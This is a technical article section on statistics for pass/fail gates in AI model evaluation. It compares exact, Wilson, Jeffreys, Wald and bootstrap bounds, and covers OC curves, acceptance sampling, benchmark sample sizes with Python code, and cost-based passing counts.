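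The next table shows the passing count for each method, with the false-pass rate in brackets where it exceeds 5%. The Jeffreys column uses the unmodified bound.

| Threshold | Exact | Wilson | Mid-P | Jeffreys | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 83 (6.8%) |
| 85% | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 (7.5%) |
| 90% | 92 | 92 | 92 | 91 (7.3%) | 91 (7.3%) |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 (13.6%) |
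| 97% | none | 96 (5.4%) | 96 (5.4%) | 96 (5.4%) | 95 (21%) |
| 99% | none | none | none | none | 96 (38%) |

### Tests in language-model evaluation

The Wald interval is common in language-model evaluation, where people often justify it by the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each they simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four benchmark sizes, from 3 questions to 100. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

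The simulation's 2.5-point shortfall is an average over every accuracy from 0% to 100%, and it counts errors at both ends of the interval. A gate uses only one threshold and one end. On 96 items with a 95% threshold, the lower Wald bound is above the true rate 13.6% of the time, while the corresponding upper bound is below it only 2.2% of the time. A two-sided study adds these two error rates together, which hides the difference between them.

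The paper also shows real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some Wald error bars have zero width and others extend below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all true pass rates as equally likely. They reject the exact interval as too wide.

Their Bayesian alternative is very close to the exact bound. With a uniform prior, the lower bound is a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. This equals the exact bound for a model with one more correct answer on a benchmark with one more item. On 96 items, it leads to the same pass or fail decisions as the exact rule at every threshold in the table above. A perfect score has a bound of 96.96%, just below 97%.

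Another popular method is the bootstrap, which uses the observed answers as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws 96 answers at random from the 96 that the model gave, allowing repeats, and computes the score. It does this thousands of times, and the 5th percentile of the resulting scores serves as the lower bound. (Statisticians call this version the percentile bootstrap.)

If the model answers all 96 items correctly, every bootstrap resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap lower bound is 100%. Resampling only reuses the observed answers, so it can't account for mistakes when there are none among them. With 95 correct answers, the bootstrap bound is 96.9%, compared with an exact bound of 95.2%.

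With 94 correct answers and a 95% threshold, whether the model passes under the bootstrap can depend on the random seed. Each resample has a 5.08% chance of containing 91 or fewer correct answers, so the theoretical 5th percentile is 91 out of 96, or 94.8%, and the model fails. But in about a third of runs of 10,000 resamples, fewer than 5% of the resamples contain 91 or fewer correct answers. The 5th percentile is then 92 out of 96, or 95.8%, and the model passes.

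The bootstrap does better when the true accuracy isn't close to 0% or 100%. In 2026, Indeed, the job-search company, simulated a model with a true accuracy of 70% on 100 inputs, with one run per input. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of 2,000 trials. A model with 70% accuracy practically never gets 100 out of 100, so the simulation doesn't test the case where the method fails. Bowyer and his co-authors included accuracies close to 0% and 100%, and found that the bootstrap's coverage fell short. Indeed recommends the bootstrap partly because the same procedure works for complicated metrics that have no simple formula. There is a simple formula for a count of right answers on a fixed benchmark, so the gate gains little from resampling.

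### Is the exact bound too cautious?

Many statisticians prefer approximate intervals to exact ones. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull argued for them in their 1998 paper *Approximate Is Better than "Exact"*. Brown and his co-authors later called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. For benchmarks with more than 40 items, they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds a few imaginary right and wrong answers before applying the Wald formula.

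Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with the paper. George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little, and that the critics had not shown how large the waste was.

Thulin later calculated that the exact one-sided bound is, on average, farther from the true rate than the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2*n). For 96 items this is 0.52 percentage points, or half an item. The difference makes every published error bar a little wider, but it affects a pass/fail decision only if it changes the passing count. This happens at 90%, where the Jeffreys bound accepts 91 correct answers, and at 97%, where it accepts a perfect score. In both cases, accepting the Jeffreys count breaks the 5% limit.

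For benchmarks of this size, Brown and his co-authors recommend an interval whose one-sided version gives the same verdict as the exact rule at all six thresholds in the comparison table. This version adds about 1.35 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones.

Part of the dispute is over what "95%" should mean. Those who favour approximate intervals often want coverage to average 95% over all possible true rates, so that too much coverage at one rate can make up for too little at another. This is reasonable for a researcher who reports intervals for many different models. But a gate has one threshold, known in advance, and excessive caution about a model with a true rate of 40% does not make up for passing a model at 97% too often.

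Approximate methods usually have their worst coverage near 0% and 100%. That is often a reasonable defence of them in surveys, where few people need estimates so close to the extremes, but many gates set their thresholds at 95% or higher. Thulin computed the lowest coverage of several two-sided 95% intervals for true rates between 1% and 99%. With 250 observations, it was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for Wilson's. Neither reached 94% even with 2,000 observations.

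Most of this evidence concerns two-sided intervals and does not automatically apply to one-sided bounds. A true rate near 100% skews the distribution of scores, leaving a long tail of low scores and little room above. Brown and his co-authors note that this skewness can cause more error in a one-sided bound than the jumps between whole-item scores do, whereas the jumps cause more of the error in a two-sided interval. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) gives the same reason why good one-sided intervals are harder to construct. In a 2005 study of one-sided intervals, Tony Cai, one of the three authors of the 2001 paper, found that the Wald and Wilson bounds performed very poorly, so Thulin leaves them out of his comparison.

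The 96-item figures support that judgement for the Wald bound. It seems harsh for Wilson's bound, whose false-pass rate stays below 7% at any threshold of 80% or more. Still, a good record in two-sided studies is not enough, as a perfect score shows. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval uses a *z* of 1.96 and allows an error rate of 2.5%. With 96 items, a model whose true rate equals the Wilson limit for a perfect score would get that score 2.3% of the time, which is within the allowance. With the one-sided *z* of 1.645, the same calculation gives 6.9%, which exceeds the 5% allowance.

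Brown and his co-authors also say that better exact intervals exist when coverage must be guaranteed. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, explain how to get them by inverting a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests at half the error level each. This can shorten the interval by dividing the error unevenly between the two ends. A gate that uses only a lower bound already gives the whole 5% to one end, leaving none to divide. The first table in this section shows that requiring one fewer correct answer breaks the 5% limit at every threshold, so no other rule based on a minimum number of correct answers can be more lenient and keep the guarantee.

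The exact bound's guarantee depends on the binomial model, which may be the best argument for approximate methods. Thulin concedes that when the model only roughly describes the data, even an exact method has approximate coverage. Benchmark items are often related, and this can add more false passes than choosing Wilson's bound over the exact one. But related items are a weak reason to prefer Wilson's bound, because its false-pass rate exceeds 5% even when the items are independent.

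Correcting an approximate method can also require more observations than using the exact one. Thulin considers a Jeffreys interval adjusted so that its coverage never falls below 95%. With 1,000 to 1,500 observations, this means lowering its error level from 5% to about 4%, which widens the interval. For a true rate of 50% and an expected width of four percentage points, the ordinary exact interval needs 186 fewer observations than the adjusted Jeffreys interval.

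The exact rule seems the better default for a gate. When a pass releases a model, a false pass may have serious consequences, and the exact calculation takes one line of code. An approximate bound is useful for quick error bars on a chart, where a discrepancy of 0.3 points does no harm. If the organisation wants to accept 83 correct answers at an 80% threshold, it can state that it accepts a false-pass rate of 6.8%, rather than use the Wald bound, which also accepts 83 but at a nominal rate of 5%.

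At a 97% threshold, a perfect score on 96 items would pass if the evaluators switched to Wilson's bound. That bound would also accept a perfect score on only 88 items, and a model with a true accuracy of exactly 97% would pass that test 6.9% of the time. The exact bound requires at least 99 items, so the sound way to make the 96-item benchmark passable is to write three more items.

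## Trading false passes against false fails: cut-off, error level and number of items

The exact rule passes a model whose true pass rate equals the threshold no more than 5% of the time, but it sets no limit on false fails. On the 96-item benchmark with an 80% threshold, a model whose true pass rate is 85% fails about 70% of the time. Evaluators can reduce that figure by writing more items or by accepting lower scores, though accepting lower scores also passes more models that should fail.

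### The chance of passing at each true pass rate

An operating characteristic curve, or OC curve, shows how likely a model is to pass at every true pass rate. For a passing count of *c* on *n* items, its height at a true pass rate *p* is

$$\mathrm{OC}(p) = P(X \ge c \mid p).$$

This is the same tail sum that defines the exact lower bound, except that *c* is now fixed and *p* varies. At the threshold, the height of the curve is the false-pass rate. Above the threshold, its height is the power, and the false-fail rate is 100% minus the power.

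The next table gives points on the curves for three gates on 96 items, each with its exact passing count.

| True pass rate | 80% gate (84 to pass) | 90% gate (92 to pass) | 95% gate (95 to pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 3.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 84% | 3.1% | under 0.1% |
| 92% | 96% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 47% | 4.4% |
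| 97% | over 99.9% | 84% | 21% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 96% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 75% |

With the 80% gate, a model's chance of passing stays near zero until its true pass rate reaches about 78%, climbs steeply between about 82% and 92%, and then levels off just below 100%. Between 85% and 90%, each extra percentage point of true pass rate adds about eleven percentage points to the chance of passing. A model needs a true pass rate of about 87% to have an even chance of passing.

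An ideal gate would fail every model whose true pass rate is at or below the threshold and pass every model above it. With more items, the chance of passing rises more steeply around the threshold, but no finite benchmark separates the models perfectly. A model at 80.1% will fail the 80% gate almost as often as one at 80%, unless the benchmark is enormous. So besides the threshold, evaluators need to choose a true pass rate high enough that failing a model at that rate would be a real loss. With 96 items, a model has an 80% chance of passing the 80% gate if its true pass rate is just under 90%, and an 80% chance of passing the 90% gate if it is just under 97%.

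Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, criticised US defence testers for leaving out the risk of failing a good system. In one of his examples, a system must work at least 90% of the time, the testers can run only 50 trials, and they accept at most a 10% chance of passing a system that works exactly 90% of the time. The test then allows only one failure, so a system that works 95% of the time, and therefore fails half as often as permitted, passes only 28% of the time.

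### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

The same problem arises in manufacturing. A buyer who receives a large batch of parts, called a lot, often can't inspect them all, and some tests destroy the part. The buyer therefore inspects a sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to the number of defective parts in the sample. This practice, called acceptance sampling, became common during the Second World War. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes a plan by two numbers, the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the largest number of defective parts in the sample with which the buyer still accepts the lot. In these terms, the 80% gate is a plan with a sample size of 96 and an acceptance number of 12.

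In acceptance sampling, the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad lot, and the producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good one. In a pass/fail test of a model, these are the false-pass and false-fail rates. The older names are useful because they show who is harmed by each error. When a developer tests its own model, much of the harm from a false pass falls on its customers, while most of the harm from a false fail falls on the developer. That seems a good reason not to let the developer alone choose the passing count.

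Acceptance sampling also uses two quality levels, where many gates use one. Truett describes them as the level of performance you want to pass and the level you want to fail. For a system that should pass at 90% and fail at 80%, with a 10% limit on each risk, he gets a plan of 86 trials with up to 12 failures. The actual risks are 8.6% for the producer and 9.9% for the consumer. The 96-item gate also allows 12 wrong answers but has ten more items, which lowers the consumer's risk to 3.8% and raises the producer's to 16%.

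The symbol *α* can mislead evaluators who borrow plans or software from acceptance sampling. In that field, a lot counts as good until the sample shows otherwise, so *α* is usually the producer's risk. The gates here treat a model as inadequate until its score shows otherwise, so *α* is the consumer's risk. Someone who enters 5% in a box labelled "alpha" may therefore be limiting false fails and leaving false passes to another setting. Checking the result against the OC curve is safer, because the curve has the same meaning under either convention. Kiermeier (2008) wrote a software package that draws the curve for a given plan and checks it against stated acceptance probabilities.

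### Moving the passing count on a fixed benchmark

With 96 items and an 80% threshold, the only remaining choice is the passing count. Raising it reduces false passes and adds false fails.

| Passing count | False-pass rate at 80% | False-fail rate at 90% | False-fail rate at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 11.3% | 5.4% | 48% |
| 83 | 6.8% | 9.7% | 59% |
| 84 | 3.8% | 16% | 70% |
| 85 | 2.0% | 25% | 79% |
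| 86 | 0.9% | 36% | 87% |
| 87 | 0.4% | 50% | 92% |

Requiring 87 correct answers instead of 84 cuts the false-pass rate to about a tenth, but a model at 90% then fails half the time. At 83, the two error rates are fairly close for a model at 90%. The benchmark is too small to separate 85% from 80%, because every count in the table gives a model at 85% a false-fail rate near 50% or higher.

A gate can accidentally use a stricter error level than the one it states. *AgentAssay* (2026), a scheme for testing AI agents whose results can vary between runs, passes an agent when the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the threshold. It includes a proof that the chance of a false pass is at most *α*. That claim is true, but the proof uses a two-sided interval, so a nominal 5% rule works as a 2.5% rule. On 96 items with an 80% threshold, this raises the passing count from 84 to 85, and the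 share of models with a true pass rate of 90% that fail rises from a sixth to a quarter. In practice the scheme uses Wilson's interval, which also requires 85 passes here.

Lowering both error rates takes more items. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) gives exact designs for small medical trials, where a new treatment must show a minimum success rate before a larger trial begins. One design, for distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one, requires 149 successes in 171 patients and has a false-pass rate of at most 1% and a false-fail rate of at most 10%. With 96 items, keeping the false-pass rate below 1% for the same comparison means accepting a false-fail rate of at least 36%.

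### Finding the number of items

Evaluators who haven't yet written the benchmark can start from the error rates they will accept and work out the number of items.

1. Choose the threshold *p*₀.
2. Choose a higher rate *p*₁ at which a model is good enough that failing it would be a costly mistake.
3. Choose the error level *α* and the power. Many designs use 5% and 80%, which means that one good model in five fails.
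4. For each number of items *n*, find the passing count from the exact tail at *p*₀, then compute the chance that a model at *p*₁ reaches it.
5. Take the smallest *n* that gives the required power, and check that slightly larger benchmarks do too.

The last check is necessary because adding an item can lower the power. The next table shows this for an 80% threshold, a good model at 90% and an error level of 5%.

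| Items | Wrong answers allowed | False-pass rate at 80% | Power at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 10 | 4.6% | 80.6% |
| 87 | 10 | 2.7% | 74.9% |
| 88 | 11 | 4.6% | 83.3% |
| 93 | 11 | 2.7% | 78.2% |
| 94 | 12 | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| 96 | 12 | 3.8% | 83.9% |
| 99 | 12 | 2.8% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | 87.6% |

From 82 to 87 items, the rule allows ten wrong answers, so power and the false-pass rate both fall as items are added. At 88 items it allows eleven, and both jump back up. The documentation for SAS, a commercial statistics package, calls this pattern a sawtooth and warns that the loss of power is sometimes substantial. The loss is larger at higher thresholds. For a 90% threshold and a model with a true accuracy of 95%, power falls from 47% with 96 items to 42% with 102, then jumps to 59% with 103.

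A'Hern's tables list the smallest size that meets the requirement, which for 80% against 90% is 82 items with 72 correct. That size is fine if the benchmark will certainly have 82 items, but evaluators often discard a few after finding an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, and others may replace some and end up with one more. With 83 items, the power falls to 79.5%. If we require at least 80% power at ten consecutive sizes, the smallest starting size is 94, so the 96-item benchmark is just large enough.

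The following Python code does the search:

```
from scipy.stats import binom

def passing_count(n, p0, alpha):
    for c in range(n + 1):
        if binom.sf(c - 1, n, p0) <= alpha:    # chance of c or more
            return c
    return None                                # no score passes

def power(n, p0, p1, alpha):
    c = passing_count(n, p0, alpha)
    return 0 if c is None else binom.sf(c - 1, n, p1)

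def items_needed(p0, p1, alpha, target, run=10):
    n = 1
    while any(power(m, p0, p1, alpha) < target
              for m in range(n, n + run)):
        n += 1
    return n

items_needed(0.80, 0.90, 0.05, 0.80)           # 94
items_needed(0.80, 0.90, 0.05, 0.80, run=1)    # 82
```

Another way to choose the number of items is to fix the number of wrong answers allowed first. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, finds the fewest trials that can establish a required reliability with a given number of failures. For ten, eleven, twelve and thirteen wrong answers at an 80% threshold, this method gives 82, 88, 94 and 100 items, which are the peaks of the sawtooth in power. A team with 96 items would get slightly more power by dropping two at random before the test, though adding four would help more.

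Collins's report also shows that the numbers in such a plan are easy to confuse. Its summary tells a client that 29 trials without a failure establish 95% reliability with 90% confidence. The worked example later in the report correctly gives 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The summary's claim would require 45 trials without a failure. In a gate's documentation, the threshold, confidence level and power may all be values such as 80%, 90% or 95%, so each needs a label wherever it appears.

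### A formula for a first estimate

A normal approximation gives a rough answer without any search. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, gives this formula for a one-sided test:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,s_0 + b\,s_1}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here *s*₀ is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result at the threshold, √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)), and *s*₁ is the same quantity at the good model's rate. The multipliers *a* and *b* come from the normal curve, with *a* = 1.645 for a 5% error level and *b* = 0.842 for 80% power. The first term in the numerator allows for a model at the threshold scoring above its true rate by luck, and the second allows for a good model scoring below its true rate. The passing count has to leave room for both, so *p*₀ and *p*₁ must be far enough apart.

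For 80% against 90%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3, or about 0.911. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 and squaring gives about 83 items. NIST's continuity correction adds 1 divided by the gap, or 10 items, for a total of 93. The uncorrected figure happens to be close to the smallest exact size of 82, and the corrected one to the steadier size of 94.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed, because the formula for that number has the square of the gap in its denominator. The exact sizes in this table come from A'Hern and are for a 5% error level.

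| Threshold | Good model | Formula, 80% power | Exact, 80% power | Exact, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 32 | 30 (28 correct) | 44 (40 correct) |
| 80% | 90% | 83 | 82 (72 correct) | 112 (97 correct) |
| 80% | 85% | 368 | 359 (300 correct) | 495 (411 correct) |
| 85% | 95% | 60 | 59 (55 correct) | 76 (70 correct) |
| 85% | 90% | 283 | 281 (249 correct) | 379 (334 correct) |
| 90% | 95% | 184 | 179 (168 correct) | 239 (223 correct) |

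For a good model with a true accuracy of 82% and a threshold of 80%, the formula gives about 2,400 items. Few teams could write and check that many by hand for one pass/fail decision.

Detecting a gap of a given size takes fewer items at higher thresholds, because scores vary less near 100%. Telling 95% from 90%, for example, takes half as many items as telling 85% from 80%. A high threshold still isn't easy to test, because a model can't exceed it by much: at most five points for a 95% threshold.

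A'Hern warns that the approximation can mislead in small trials. With one standard design based on it, 34 patients were supposed to be enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 5% one with 90% power and a 5% error level. Exact calculation gave 84% power and a 3% error level, and meeting the requirement took 38 patients. A'Hern adds that exact sample sizes are typically larger than approximate ones. For the high thresholds in the table they are slightly smaller, probably because the distribution of scores is skewed the other way, with a thinner upper tail. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, tabulate sample sizes for both the exact test and the score test, which underlies Wilson's bound.

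A'Hern also gives a quick check for a finished plan. The passing count, as a share of the items, should lie between the threshold and the good model's rate. For the 80% gate it is 87.5%, between the 80% threshold and the good model's 90%. A published cancer-trial design failed this check. It was meant to tell a 75% success rate from a 60% one, but required 91 successes in 98 patients, or 93%, so a treatment with the hoped-for 75% rate would almost never have passed.

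### The assumed rate of a good model

Of the four choices, *p*₁ is the easiest to get wrong and can change the answer most. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) calculates how many items are needed to test a program that sorts messages from Kinyarwanda-speaking patients by urgency. The specification required the program to recognise more than 91% of critical cases. The calculation used exact two-sided 95% intervals and required 80% power at the chosen size and at the next nine sizes.

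| Assumed true rate | Critical cases needed for a 91% threshold |
|---|---|
| 97% | 145 |
| 95% | 365 |
| 93% | 1,535 |

A four-point difference in the assumption between the first and last rows multiplies the number of items needed by more than ten. Bayizere planned on 95% and pointed out how much the number of items depends on this assumption.

If a hospital would be glad to have a program that recognises 95% of critical cases, it should plan the benchmark for 95%, whatever the developers expect of their current version. Planning for a more optimistic figure requires fewer cases, but makes the hospital more likely to reject a program it would want. With 145 cases, a program could miss at most six and still pass. A program that recognises 97% of critical cases would pass about 85% of the time, but one that recognises 95% would pass only about 41% of the time, so the hospital would probably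 reject it.

The two-sided interval also increases these sample sizes. By the normal approximation, a one-sided test at 5% would need nearly a quarter fewer cases for a program at 95%. Bayizere treats all the sizes as minimums because the calculation assumes independent items, and the items in the project's test data are related to one another.

A benchmark can be large enough for a model to pass and still be too small, as another requirement in the same project shows. The program should label a critical case as routine less than 1% of the time. If it makes no such mistake in 368 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is below 1%. But a program that makes the mistake in one case in 500, a fifth of the limit, has only a 48% chance of getting through 368 cases without one. Bayizere gives 720 cases as the number needed for 80% power, rising to 2,470 if the true error rate is one in 200.

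### Setting the error level from the costs

The mathematics does not require a 5% error level. Truett would ideally hold the producer's risk to 5%, and to 10% at most, but reports that it is as high as 20% in many US defence tests, to save money. A'Hern accepts a false-pass rate above 5% when it is reasonable to start the next trial with less confidence in the treatment, because that trial is larger and will probably expose a treatment that passed by luck. Similarly, a model gate can have a higher false-pass rate if a pass leads to a limited trial with close monitoring than if it leads to release to everybody.

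When the organisation can put rough figures on its errors, it can calculate the passing count that costs least. Suppose that releasing an inadequate model costs a company $100,000 in refunds and repairs, and holding back a good one costs $10,000 in delay. Half of the candidates are good, with a true pass rate of 90%, and the others are exactly at the 80% threshold. With a passing count of 84, the expected cost per candidate is

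$$0.5 \times 3.8\% \times \$100{,}000 \;+\; 0.5 \times 16.1\% \times \$10{,}000 \approx \$2{,}700.$$

The other passing counts give these costs:

| Passing count | Cost of false passes | Cost of false fails | Total per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | $3,400 | $500 | $3,900 |
| 84 | $1,900 | $800 | $2,700 |
| 85 | $1,000 | $1,300 | $2,200 |
| 86 | $500 | $1,800 | $2,300 |
| 87 | $200 | $2,500 | $2,700 |

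A cut-off of 85 costs this company the least and gives a false-pass rate of 2%. The usual 5% rule sets the cut-off at 84 and costs about $500 more per candidate.

There is a shortcut that avoids computing the whole table. Write *g* for the share of good candidates, *C*<sub>FP</sub> for the cost of a false pass and *C*<sub>FF</sub> for the cost of a false fail. A score of *k* should pass if

$$\frac{P(X=k \mid p_1)}{P(X=k \mid p_0)} \;\ge\; \frac{1-g}{g}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FF}}.$$

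The left side is how many times more likely the score is for a good model than for one at the threshold. It is about 4.8 for 84 correct answers and 10.9 for 85. Each further correct answer replaces a wrong one. A right answer is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from the good model and a wrong one is half as likely, so the left side grows by a factor of 1.125/0.5 = 2.25. The right side is 10 in the example, so 84 fails and 85 passes.

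The shortcut also shows that a tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the passing count by about three items, so it makes little difference whether a false pass costs $80,000 or $120,000.

| Share of good candidates | Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail | Cheapest passing count | False-pass rate | False-fail rate at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 83 | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 83 | 6.8% | 9.7% |
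| 50% | 10 times | 85 | 2.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 10 times | 88 | 0.15% | 63% |

When only a tenth of the candidates are good, the gate must be much stricter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 34 inadequate models and 84 good ones would pass with a passing count of 84, so 29% of the passes would be false. With a count of 88, about one inadequate model and 37 good ones would pass. Testing still saves the company little, because the best 96-item gate costs about $770 per candidate, while rejecting every candidate without a test would cost $1,000 per candidate in lost good models.

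The same figures can show whether more items are worth writing. In the earlier case with equal numbers of good and inadequate candidates, A'Hern's design with 171 items would cost at most about $1,000 per candidate, compared with $2,200 for the best 96-item gate. If the company expects to test 20 candidates, the extra 75 items are worth about $25,000, or roughly $330 each.

Real candidates have a range of true pass rates, not just two, and a fuller calculation would average over that range. The share of good candidates is also a guess, but a wrong guess does limited harm if the organisation uses it only to choose the passing count before the test. Even if that count isn't the best trade-off between false passes and false fails, the table still gives the correct false-pass rate for a model at the threshold, because that rate depends only on the threshold, the number of items and the passing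 count.

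## What has to cross the threshold: the score, the lower bound or the upper bound

To determine a passing count, a rule must state whether the score, the lower bound or the upper bound has to cross the threshold, as well as the error level and the number of items. Suppose a model gets 80 of 96 items right (83.3%) and the threshold is 80%. The exact lower bound is about 76% and the exact upper bound about 89%. The model passes if its score must reach 80%, but not if its lower bound must. The result doesn't show that the model falls short either, because that would take an upper bound below 80%.

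With a 5% error level for each bound, the score reaches 80% at 77 correct answers, and the lower bound reaches it at 84. The upper bound drops below 80% at 69 or fewer. From 70 to 83 correct answers, the verdict is undecided because the result doesn't establish whether the true pass rate is above or below the threshold.

| True pass rate | Score reaches 80% (77 or more) | Lower bound above 80% (84 or more) | Undecided (70 to 83) | Upper bound below 80% (69 or fewer) |
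|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6% | under 0.1% | 31% | 69% |
| 75% | 14% | 0.2% | 72% | 27% |
| 80% | 54% | 3.8% | 93% | 3.5% |
| 85% | 92% | 30% | 70% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Comparing the raw score with the threshold always produces a pass or a fail, but for a model near the threshold that result is little better than a coin toss. With the two bounds, a pass or fail is rarely wrong, but 96 items are often too few to decide either way. Even a model whose true accuracy is 75% or 85% is left undecided about 70% of the time.

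Each bound can have the full 5% chance of error, because a model's true rate can't be both above and below 80%, so only one of the two definite verdicts can be wrong. Together the bounds form a 90% interval. Using an exact two-sided 95% interval instead would also leave scores of 69 and 84 undecided.

If a model is released only on a pass, "undecided" and "fail" both block its release, but they call for different next steps. An undecided result, such as 82 correct, is a reason to write more items, while a fail, such as 65 correct, is a reason to improve the model.

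Some rules give a definite "fail" on much weaker evidence than a "pass". *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a test report on a model that chooses among listed options, gives a pass for most tests when the whole 95% interval is on the safe side of the threshold, but a fail when the point estimate is on the wrong side. With 96 items and an 80% threshold, a score of 85 or more passes and a score of 76 or fewer fails. A model with a true pass rate of 82% would fail about 27% of the time. This is a reasonable cautious default, provided readers know that "fail" only means a score below the threshold.

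### An undecided verdict on a medical benchmark

The October 2026 verdict on Epstein's Australian clinical benchmark was undecided because the leading model's interval (87.1% to 96.0%) contained the 95% threshold. In that case, his rule is to add more items. He calculates that if the model kept scoring 92.7% (127 of 137), it would take about 350 items to bring the whole interval below 95%.

Two mistakes in the answer key could change the verdict. If one of the leader's 127 correct answers matched a wrong key, the interval would run from 86.2% to 95.5% and still contain the threshold. With two such matches, it would run from 85.3% to 94.9%, and the verdict would become "models fail". A clear pass would take 136 or 137 correct answers. One doctor wrote all the keys, and independent reviewers have not yet checked them. Epstein has already found one, on rheumatic fever, that followed a superseded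 guideline. Before that correction, the leader was credited with 126 correct answers, so losing one of them to a wrong key would have changed the verdict to "models fail".

The verdict also depends on the choice of interval. Epstein uses Wilson's formula, but the exact two-sided 95% interval for 125 of 137 reaches about 95.4%, so with the exact interval even two wrong keys would leave the verdict undecided. A one-sided exact test at the 5% level would give "fail", with a p-value of 4.2%.

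Epstein raised the threshold from 90% after seeing results, arguing that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The change did not affect October's verdict, but it made "models fail" easier to reach, and Epstein discloses that this verdict would have continued the project. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should agree on thresholds during the design phase, because disputes at the final assessment do more harm. They should also agree then on whether the score or one of its bounds must cross the threshold. Otherwise, someone who has already seen a score of 80 out of 96 can choose between a pass and an undecided verdict by comparing the 80% threshold with either the score or the bounds.

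### Safety margins

Another option is to require the raw score to exceed the threshold by a few points. Measurement engineers call this margin a guard band. If a part may weigh at most 100 grams and the scale can be off by up to half a gram, an inspector who accepts only readings of 99.5 grams or less will not accept an overweight part.

A benchmark's measurement error depends on the number of items, so a fixed margin gives very different protection on benchmarks of different sizes. The next table compares a five-point margin above an 80% threshold with the exact rule.

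| Items | Correct answers needed with a five-point margin | False-pass rate at 80% | Correct answers needed under the exact rule | Margin this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 26% | 28 | 13.3 points |
| 96 | 82 | 11.3% | 84 | 7.5 points |
| 400 | 340 | 0.6% | 334 | 3.5 points |

The exact rule in effect adds a margin that shrinks as the benchmark grows. A separate margin can still help protect against problems the binomial calculation leaves out, such as wrong answer keys. An organisation that wants both can require the lower bound to reach 85%, which takes 88 correct answers out of 96.

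*SFGA* (2026), a scheme for checking training data before an organisation buys it, treats a result as borderline and sends it to a more expensive review if the interval contains the threshold or the estimate is within five percentage points of it. On 96 items with an 80% threshold, the five-point band covers 72 to 81 correct answers, all of which are already borderline because their intervals contain the threshold. Above roughly 250 items, the interval is narrower than the band, so the band also sends some results to review whose intervals exclude the threshold.

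A margin can also reduce false fails. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test AI agents together with a policy for sending some of their work to a human reviewer. They first search for the cheapest policy that seems to reach five percentage points above the target reliability, then test it on new cases, where the exact 95% lower bound must reach the target itself. Without the margin, a policy exactly as reliable as the target would almost always fail the second step. Even with it, a policy may well fail. In their clinical case study, the target is 76%, and by NIST's formula for a one-sided test at 5%, a system with a true reliability of 81% would need about 430 new cases for an 80% chance of qualifying.

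### Two-part rules

A rule can set thresholds for both the score and the lower bound. If both thresholds are 80%, the score requirement is redundant, because the lower bound is always below the score. The score requirement can change the result only when the two thresholds differ.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence carries any information, using one threshold for the observed share and another for its lower bound. After each answer, the model chooses to keep or withdraw it. A model that keeps nearly all its wrong answers gives a useless signal. The signal counts as invalid if the model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers and the lower end of the Wilson 95% interval for that share is above 90%. If the share meets its threshold but the lower bound doesn't, the result is "indeterminate". A similar check applies to models that withdraw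 at least 50% of their correct answers, with a lower bound above 40%.

With 96 wrong answers, the signal is invalid under this rule if the model keeps 93 or more, and indeterminate if it keeps 92. A model whose true share is exactly 90% keeps 93 or more about 1% of the time, and one at exactly 95% does so about 29% of the time. An "invalid" result is therefore strong evidence that the share is above 90% but much weaker evidence that it is above 95%, the figure a reader is likely to remember.

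The interval requirement makes the screen depend on how many mistakes a model makes:

| Share of wrong answers that the model kept | Wrong answers needed for an "invalid" verdict |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35 |
| 97% | 71 |
| 96% | 97 |
| 95% | 139 |

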